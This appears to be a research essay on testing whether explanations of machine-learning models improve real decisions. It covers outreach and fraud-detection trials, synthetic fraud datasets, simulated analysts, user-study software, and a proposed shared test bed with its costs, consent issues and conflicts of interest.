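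Guerdan and colleagues also point out that many laboratory tasks avoid these problems completely. The fat content of a meal, for example, is the same whatever a participant guesses, so the researchers always know the right answer. This makes such experiments much easier to interpret, but they leave out a central difficulty of decisions about bail, loans or child welfare.

The best test cases for the outreach trial would come from a randomised control group, whose members did not receive the new help. Johnson County has one, though its members could still use the centre's existing services. It includes only 232 people in the highest-risk tier, too few for four arms that each need 385 different selected people. The researchers could add cases from before the outreach began, if policing and the jail's practices had not changed much since.

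### What a replay leaves out

Even with reliable outcomes, choosing people from old files differs from doing the job. A clinician in a replay does not have to phone anyone or explain to a colleague why they left someone off the list. This might make clinicians less careful, or more willing to trust their own judgement.

A replay also removes information. Guerdan and colleagues note that social workers draw on what they hear in phone calls, and doctors on test results that the model never receives. If clinicians in the trial cannot make a call or ask a colleague who knows the person, they have less information besides the explanation. The explanation may then seem more useful than it would be at work, or clinicians may fail to notice when it is wrong.

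Live decisions would solve both problems but bring back the previous one, because real outreach may change who returns to jail. As a compromise, clinicians could choose people from current cases, and the county could assign outreach at random among those selected. The researchers would then calculate precision from the people who did not receive it. When there are more suitable people than places, some have to go without anyway, and a lottery is a defensible way to choose. Rodolfa and colleagues made a similar argument for their control group, whose members could still get help through existing services. But the researchers would have to wait a year for the outcomes, and clinicians would have to select twice as many people to leave the same number for the calculation.

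*Learning over weeks.* A trial that lasts a few days cannot show how clinicians' use of explanations changes with experience. Researchers could run a longer trial and compare early decisions with later ones. But in a replay they can reveal the outcome of each case immediately, while clinicians at work would wait up to a year. A trial with instant feedback might therefore show a benefit that would take years to appear in practice.

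*Disputed goals.* Precision measures efficiency, but Amarasinghe and colleagues note that real projects usually have an equity goal as well. In Johnson County, among people who later returned to jail, the model had selected white people at a 50% higher rate than non-white people. Rodolfa and colleagues found that using different score thresholds for different groups could reduce this gap without lowering precision. Clinicians could widen or narrow the gap when they overrule the model, so a trial should report the gap for each arm.

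The people at highest risk may also not be the ones who benefit most from help. The field trial tested this by contacting people at high, medium and low risk. Effects were largest and most consistent in the highest-risk group, whose use of the centre's services rose by 10.8 percentage points. Their arrests fell by 6 points, but that result was only suggestive (p = 0.10). Choosing people by risk therefore seems sensible for this programme, but another programme might do more for people with less severe problems.

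Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the "Oracle Test", in which people imagine that a model predicts its target perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. Several would remain for the outreach model. A booking for missing a court date counts the same as one for a violent crime, and bookings depend partly on where the police patrol. If an explanation helped clinicians notice and select someone in a severe crisis who was never arrested, the trial would count the choice as wrong and the explanation as harmful. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking the selections against other outcomes, such as ambulance calls or days spent in jail.

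### Dimensions of realism

A study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so describing each respect separately is more useful than calling the whole study realistic. The main respects are the decision, the metric, the users, the data, the other information and actions available to users, the consequences, the time pressure, and how long people use the explanations. Few studies can be realistic in all of them, so researchers have to decide which matter most for the intended use.

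| Use of explanations | Where realism matters most | What can usually be simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Faults like those in real projects; developers as users | Consequences |
| Trust and adoption | Consequences; officials who would answer for the choice | Time pressure |
| Whether to intervene | Expert users; share of true cases; metric; time pressure | Range of actions |
| How to intervene | Range of actions; knowledge of the person; results of each action | Share of true cases |
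| Recourse | Affected people; changes they can really make; time to make them | Professional expertise |

Researchers can run a debugging test in a laboratory, because developers examine a model there in much the same way as they do at work. Making the model's faults realistic is harder. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise early experiments in which researchers introduced errors into simple models and showed the explanations to Mechanical Turk workers.

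To test adoption, a test bed needs users who face consequences for relying on the AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an argument by Jacovi and colleagues that people can show trust in an AI only if they have something to lose by relying on it. A crowd worker who rates their trust in a model at four out of five risks nothing, whereas a police chief who adopts it may have to defend that choice in public.

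The outreach and fraud designs test the decision whether to intervene. Here, substitutes for expert staff are a serious weakness.

Choosing how to intervene is probably the hardest use of explanations to test. A pupil at risk of not graduating might need tutoring, transport or protection from bullying, and the school learns only how the pupil fares after the help it gave, so old records rarely show whether an explanation led a teacher to a better choice. Researchers would need to randomise whether teachers see explanations for current pupils and then follow those pupils' progress.

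Tests of recourse need participants who are affected by the decision, many of whom are members of the public. Someone recruited online who has recently been refused a loan may be a better participant than a bank employee. But the test has to last long enough to see whether that person can follow the advice and whether the lender then changes its decision.

### Whether one setting is enough

The results of a trial with one county's clinicians may not apply to fraud analysts, surgeons or even clinicians in another county. Cheaper tests have the same limitation. A result from photographs of meals also comes from one setting, which is artificial.

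Researchers can make a single trial more useful to others by recording the features that might explain its result, such as time pressure and the users' expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing a medical error at the bedside may resemble moderating social media posts, because each involves a quick decision about one case. Both differ from the work of a scientist who can spend days studying a model's output.

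Repeated trials could test these hypotheses by changing one thing at a time. For example, a second county could run the same outreach trial with the same model and explanations. If the results differed, researchers would know to look at the staff or the population. The two fraud experiments differed in too many ways for researchers to narrow down the cause like this.

### A more gradual route

The requirements apply only to the claim that an explanation improves decisions at work. Researchers don't have to test every new idea with ninety-two clinicians, or even with eight clinicians for 32 hours each, which answers the objection that the requirements would stop most research.

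*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a three-step workflow for teams that want to establish that claim in stages. Its invented example is a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs.

The first step is to define the problem with the person who has it. "Debugging" is too vague to test, but a data scientist might suspect, for example, that the model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. The task is then to find out whether a model relies on one object to detect another that often appears with it.

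The second step is to choose methods, starting with ordinary diagnostics that might make an explanation unnecessary. If those fail, the team picks explanations that seem to suit the task and checks what each one measures. Teams can easily get this wrong, for example by reading SHAP's numbers as the effect of a small change in each input. In the example, the team compares an established kind of heatmap with a new method that finds the parts of the image that would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket.

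The third step is to evaluate the methods, starting with the tests that require the fewest resources. The team first checks that each explanation is faithful to the model. Next it trains some models on photographs in which two objects usually appear together and others on photographs in which they don't, and calculates whether the explanations can be used to tell the two groups of models apart. After these tests, it asks data scientists to identify the faulty models. AIhub's article describes the same progression in four stages: computed scores, simulated users, simplified studies, and real users doing the real task.

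*Interpretable Machine Learning* also recommends checking afterwards whether the methods with better faithfulness scores were the ones that helped people. If so, later teams would have reason to rely on those scores for similar tasks. The check needs more than two methods, because even an uninformative score would pick the better of two half the time.

The screening stages can reject a method that would have helped people, so a team might keep one or two methods that clinicians had asked for, even if they did poorly in simulation.

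For the outreach trial, the researchers could test a dozen kinds of explanation on the county's records and try the best three with social work students. They would then need clinicians to test only one or two. If the county already uses the score and intends to keep it, they could also drop the arm with data alone. With one explanation method, the trial would then have three arms, and the best-case total would fall from 1,540 selected cases to 1,155, or about 24 hours of work for each of the eight clinicians.

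## How a test bed could be shared through partnerships

Amarasinghe's team offer their fraud experiment as a template for other studies. A researcher with a new explanation method can copy the design, but would have to run it at another organisation because they cannot get the merchant's orders, its fraud model or its three analysts. If the new method then did better than SHAP had done with the fraud analysts, the reason might be the method, the staff or the cases. A test bed avoids this problem by letting several teams test their methods with the same task, data, model and users.

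Sharing also saves experts' time, because methods tested together can share comparison groups. In the outreach trial outlined earlier, clinicians have to review about 770 files in each arm, which takes 64 hours at five minutes a file. If four teams each ran their own trial with three arms (score alone, explanation and placebo), they would need 12 arms and about 770 hours. A joint trial would need six arms, one for each method and two shared comparison arms, and about 385 hours. The teams would have to test their methods at the same time, because a comparison group from an earlier trial would have had different cases and less practice. The shared placebo would also have to resemble all four explanations.

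### Proposals for shared tests

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building repositories of real tasks that need human input, similar to the public repositories of standard problems that machine learning already had. One might hold clinical cases in which the model has the patient's record but lacks some facts that only the clinician can observe. Another might hold cases of possible discrimination in lending, where the model's output is meant to help a lawyer. Ideally, each repository would be linked to domain experts who had agreed to work as evaluators. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected this to be harder than collecting datasets, but thought that crowdsourcing tools would solve the technical problems.

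Much of the software now exists. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a free package for running user studies. A researcher picks a dataset, a trained model and one of six explanation methods in a configuration file. A web application then takes each participant through a consent form, instructions, 20 decisions and a survey. The package calculates accuracy, time per case, how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice, and whether errors fell unevenly across groups. It also estimates how many participants a study needs and what they will cost. An "evaluation card" lists what researchers should report, such as what they changed after a pilot and whom they excluded.

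A hospital or bank could reuse most of the package, but it does not include experts or an organisation's own data. Its seven datasets include German credit, Adult income and COMPAS, and one of the others has only 100 cases. Its instructions for recruiting participants are written for Prolific.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Practice*, a talk to practitioners, Amarasinghe urged data scientists inside organisations to lead evaluations on their own use cases, because they are better placed to understand the details. An organisation considering hosting a test bed could also use the talk's questions for defining a use case: what decision the system informs, who makes it, how that person would use an explanation, and how to measure success.

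A more recent effort concentrated on the protocol. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, where 20 researchers met in Germany in spring 2025 to develop experiment designs that others could reuse. The group worked through three examples.

The design for intensive care is the closest to a complete trial. One bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which of ten patients to admit. The nurse first chooses alone and then sees an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency, which is right in 80% of the decisions. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, a second also sees counterfactuals, and a third also sees attributions that compare one patient with another. The researchers record whether the nurse picks the right patient, how far down the correct ranking the choice is, and whether the nurse moves towards the AI's advice when it is right and when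 it is wrong.

In the second design, medical experts correct a model that classifies tumours. They see 20 images, and the model should misclassify about three, because more mistakes could quickly destroy their trust. Developers retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it has improved. The third design tests whether explanations help people judge the fairness of a hiring system. People recruited through Prolific could play job applicants, but the seminar's participants doubted that anyone could play a hiring manager convincingly.

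Two hospitals following the intensive care design would get comparable results only if they also used the same cases and model, and the seminar produced neither. Its participants suggested taking cases from medical training, which would make sharing much easier, though teaching cases are likely to be tidier than the records on a busy ward. The design also lacks a placebo group.

### Routes to the data

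An organisation can let outsiders use its data in several ways, and each gives up some realism or makes the results harder to check:

| Route | What outsiders get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Real records without identifying details | Experts may need the missing details |
| Synthetic copy | Invented records with similar statistics | No real person or file behind a record |
| Approved access | Real records, under a signed agreement | Participants may have to qualify for access too |
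| Secure environment | Test results, after sending in their code | Developers cannot examine the cases their method gets wrong |
| Tests by insiders | Published findings | Outsiders cannot add a method or check the result |

Releasing fraud data publicly works badly because analysts rely on details that identify people, such as addresses and devices. One widely available dataset of about 300,000 European card payments hides these details by replacing the original inputs with statistical composites called V1, V2 and so on. An analyst couldn't use an explanation that V2 had raised the score. *FDB* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022) gathers public fraud datasets into one benchmark, which makes detection models easier to compare but can't restore the details that the data's owners removed.

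Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, used synthetic data for Feedzai's Bank Account Fraud datasets. The original data were online applications to open an account at a large bank. Fraudsters make such applications under stolen or invented identities, then use up the credit that comes with the account. The team first reduced the number of inputs. They trained 200 models and pooled the 30 most important inputs from each of the best five, which gave 43 different inputs. They then cut these to 30 by hand, keeping the more interpretable and less redundant ones.

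Next they added random noise to the records and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They trained 70 generative models on the noisy data to produce new records resembling it. They drew a million applications from the 2.5 million generated, keeping monthly volumes and fraud rates roughly the same as in the originals, and made sure none exactly matched a real one. They also checked that fraud models trained on synthetic applications worked on real ones. This produced six datasets of a million applications each, five of them with added biases for testing fairness.

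These datasets are much closer to an agency's data than German credit is. Only about 1% of applications are fraudulent, and the data cover eight months, so researchers can train a model on the first six and test it on the last two. But the datasets have only 30 inputs, chosen partly to avoid redundancy, while an agency's models are hard to explain because they have hundreds of overlapping inputs. The applicants are also synthetic and have no files, so analysts can't check an explanation against other records, as the fraud analysts wanted to do with the rest of the order.

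More privacy would have made the data less realistic. Jesus and colleagues tried generative methods with stronger built-in privacy guarantees, but the data were not useful enough. They settled on a level of noise they considered an acceptable compromise, and they acknowledge that some risk of identifying people remains.

MIMIC, a database of hospital records from a medical centre in Boston, many of them from intensive care, is the best-known example of approved access to clinical data. To use it, researchers take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement that restricts sharing. MIMIC would give a test bed real patients and their complications, but it has no deployed model and no nurses. Nurses who took part in a study would probably need their own approval to read the records. To protect patients, the database also shifts each patient's dates by a different amount. Researchers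 therefore can't tell which patients were in the hospital on the same night, and could not use the data to recreate a real choice between ten patients for one bed.

A secure environment can keep the records intact, because the code runs where the data is held. The EXACT platform already works this way for computed scores on artificial images. In a test with people, the experts also have to work inside the environment, and the host would have to inspect what each method displays. For example, a method that explains a decision by showing similar past cases would put other customers' records on the screen.

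Insiders can avoid all of these compromises. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) used more than 500,000 real account applications from a large European bank. It added artificial columns to the data to create known biases, then studied how models responded. A bank could test explanations in the same way, by planting a known fault and checking whether its own staff find it, but outsiders would have to trust the result.

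### The model, the screen and the experts

The host has to keep its model unchanged throughout a test so that methods tried in March and June explain the same model. It can still keep the model private. LIME needs only the model's scores for altered cases, which the host can provide without revealing how the model works. Methods that use a model's internal structure, such as the version of SHAP for decision trees, have to run on the host's own computers.

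A test bed built around a frozen model excludes one important competitor, the readable model that Rudin would use instead. The test bed could add a separate category for readable models and compare the deployed model and its best explanation with the readable model alone.

A fixed screen would exclude some methods too. A counterfactual or a set of similar cases does not fit the list of six inputs used in the fraud experiments, so a test bed needs software that its operators can change easily. Zytek and colleagues learned this with Sibyl, the system they brought to child welfare staff and a wind power company. One part of Sibyl calculates explanations, another passes them on, and a third displays them. The team rebuilt the display with a simpler tool because changing the original required a specialist. The code is public, so another organisation could connect its own model and data.

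Experts are the hardest part of a test bed to share. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) worked on a related problem, teaching a program which cases to pass to which person, and needed public data on the decisions of several identifiable people. They found only two suitable datasets, one of 4,374 chest X-rays read by a group of 22 experts and one of 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd workers. They judged it unfeasible to collect real experts' decisions on a large dataset, so they simulated 50 fraud analysts reviewing the Bank Account Fraud applications.

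Each simulated analyst makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the case:

Chance of declining a good application = σ(β₀ − αz)

Chance of approving a fraudulent one = σ(β₁ + αz)

Here z is a weighted combination of the application's details and the model's score, with weights that differ between analysts. A high z means the application looks legitimate to that analyst. The number α sets how much this impression matters, β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose β₀ and β₁ are both −2 and α is 1. For a neutral application (z = 0), the analyst has a 12% chance of error whether the application is good or fraudulent. For one that looks legitimate (z = 1), the chance of declining a good application falls to 5%, but the chance of approving a fraudulent one rises to 27%.

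Some of the analysts follow the model closely, some consider only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. Alves and colleagues also limit how many cases each analyst can handle and make some analysts unavailable at times. A test bed with real staff would need similar limits, because a method that works only when analysts have plenty of time is of little use to a busy team.

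However, the simulated analysts cannot be used to test explanations, because the formulas have no term for an explanation. A researcher could add one, but would first have to decide how much an explanation changes the chance of error, which is what the experiment is meant to measure.

### What the existing partnerships offer

Feedzai's researchers have helped create most of the parts of a fraud test bed, but the parts are incompatible. The professional analysts reviewed orders from an online merchant, whereas the public datasets contain applications to a bank. The simulated analysts review those bank applications and do not imitate the three professionals. So nobody can run a new method on the public data and compare the result with what the professionals did.

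Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who took part in the second fraud experiment, have also long worked with government agencies. The outreach programme in Johnson County already had most of what a test bed would need. The crisis team would still have to start choosing people from the list, and the county would have to decide whether outsiders' code could run on jail and mental health records.

| Example | Data | Model | People | What outsiders can reuse |
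|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fraud experiment | Real orders, private | Deployed | Three professional analysts | The design and metric |
| Bank Account Fraud | Synthetic, public | Users train their own | None | The data |
| FiFAR | Synthetic, public | Trained for the project | 50 simulated analysts | The data, decisions and workload limits |
| OpenHEXAI | Seven public datasets | Two for each dataset | Crowd workers | The software and evaluation card |
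| Sibyl | A company's turbine records, private | Built for the company | The company's staff | The software |
| Dagstuhl seminar | None | None | None | Three experiment designs |
| MIMIC | Real patients, approved access | None | None | The data, under an agreement |

Researchers can already download data, software and a protocol, but none of the seven examples gives outsiders access to professionals who use a deployed model.

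### What the organisation gains and who pays

A host learns whether explanations are worth having before it pays for them. But if it accepts methods from anyone, its experts will spend much of their time on methods it would never adopt. It could reasonably ask for compensation or a say in which methods are tested.

Zytek and colleagues thank their partner, the wind power company Iberdrola, for both funding and data. Partner funding can work when a team is building something for the partner, but it gives the partner influence over what the team studies. Charging each research team for the experts' hours would protect the host's budget but keep out doctoral students. A public research funder could instead pay for the hours as part of the cost of the test bed and let an independent panel choose the methods.

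Partners also limit what researchers can measure. Amarasinghe said in the talk that Percent Dollar Regret should ideally have been based on profit, but the team had only revenue data. An order for a $1,000 laptop with a thin margin therefore counts as much as a $1,000 order for something far more profitable. Researchers and the host should agree early on whether the host will supply the figures that the best metric needs.

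### Unfavourable results and conflicts of interest

Many results from a realistic test bed will disappoint somebody. Amarasinghe's team was able to leave the merchant unnamed, but anonymity would be harder in a shared test bed because many outsiders would know the host's identity. The agreement with the host could instead let it remove confidential details but not block a finding. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the evaluator METR. The test bed could also publicly list every method before testing begins, so that people would notice a missing result.

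A partner may also sell what the researchers are testing. Feedzai sells fraud detection, and four of the second experiment's nine authors worked there. The experiment tested three general explanation methods from other researchers and found no benefit from them, so there is no obvious sign of bias in their favour. But a company that entered its own product would have a strong reason to choose easy cases or a favourable metric. Somebody without a stake in the result should draw the cases, assign them at random and calculate the scores.

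The host and the researchers should also agree on the metric before the experiment. Amarasinghe's team set some of the weights in their regret formula only afterward. If a dozen competing teams did the same, each could argue for the weights that favored its own method.

### Consent of customers and staff

The bank's applicants had explicitly agreed to let it store and process their data. That probably made it easier to create a synthetic copy, but most applicants would not have expected researchers to read their applications. The problem is more serious for people leaving jail, whose records may include psychiatric care and who had little choice about being in the database. An ethics board should decide whether researchers need fresh consent, and the host could let people opt out. If many did, the remaining cases would no longer represent the people staff deal with.

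The experts need protection too. Alves and colleagues require each decision to be recorded with the identity of the person who made it, because their programs learn individual strengths and weaknesses. This harms nobody when the analysts are simulated, but data on real analysts might show that a particular employee wrongly rejects older customers, and replacing names with code numbers would not conceal who is who in a team of three. Staff may refuse to take part, or work more cautiously than usual, if they think their manager will see the results. The test bed's operators should keep individual results from the employer, even though the employer pays the experts' wages.

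### Overfitting and ageing data

If many teams test methods on the same cases, one will eventually look good by luck. With 20 useless methods and a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Developers will also adjust their methods to whatever scored well last time. A test bed should therefore use new cases in every round and retest any winner before anyone relies on it. New cases from the same company would not reveal whether a method suits only that company's customers and staff, so adding a second host is more useful than having a larger first one.

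Fraud data also go out of date quickly. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* notes that fraudsters learn to fool the model in use. In one version of the Bank Account Fraud data, Jesus and colleagues imitate this with signals that help detect fraud for six months and then stop working. Models did much worse on that version than on a similar one where the signals kept working.

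Replacing the cases every year keeps the test realistic but makes it hard to compare a method tested in 2027 with one tested in 2029. Repeating one familiar method, such as SHAP, in every round would help. If SHAP did much better than the year before, the reason would probably be a change in the cases or the staff, and researchers would know not to compare other methods directly across the two years.

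### A minimal specification

The specification below is an illustration assembled from these sources, and no test bed exists in this form. It uses payment fraud because cases are plentiful and their outcomes are known within months.

| Part | Minimum requirement | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Two companies that review online orders | Added here, to test more than one setting |
| Task | Approve, decline or escalate orders in the review band, at the real fraud rate | Amarasinghe |
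| Data for development | A public synthetic copy, including redundant inputs | Jesus and colleagues |
| Data for testing | Recent real orders in a secure environment, replaced every year | EXACT's private test images |
| Model | Each host's deployed model, frozen for the round | The fraud experiments |
| Screen | The analysts' usual display, with one panel that each team can design | Zytek and colleagues |
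| Experts | Six analysts from each host, with paid time and private individual results | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
| Workload | Realistic limits on cases per shift | Alves and colleagues |
| Arms | Score alone, placebo, SHAP as the repeated method, and three new methods | The fraud experiments |
| Measures | Regret with weights fixed beforehand, frauds caught, and decision time including escalations | Amarasinghe |
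| Records | A completed evaluation card for every round | Ma and colleagues |
| Control | A university assigns the cases and calculates the scores; hosts can redact but not veto | Anthropic's terms with METR, in part |

A new method would first go through inexpensive checks. Its developers would work with the synthetic copy, and the operators would compute scores and perhaps test the method with a simulated user before giving it one of the three places. Teams whose explanation did not look like a list of reasons would also have to supply a matching placebo, which would add an arm to the study.

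In the second fraud experiment, analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 59%, each arm needs about 385 fraudulent orders. At a fraud rate of 15%, that means about 2,570 orders per arm, five times as many as in that experiment. At 48 seconds per order, all six arms would take about 205 hours, or 17 hours for each of the 12 analysts, who could finish in about nine weeks by working two hours a week. At $50 an hour, a round would cost roughly $10,000 in wages. Building the secure environment would probably cost far more in the first year. The calculation assumes that each analyst reviews a random share of the orders in every arm. The sample size is for the two companies' combined result, so the test bed would need several rounds to establish whether a method helps at one company but not at the other.
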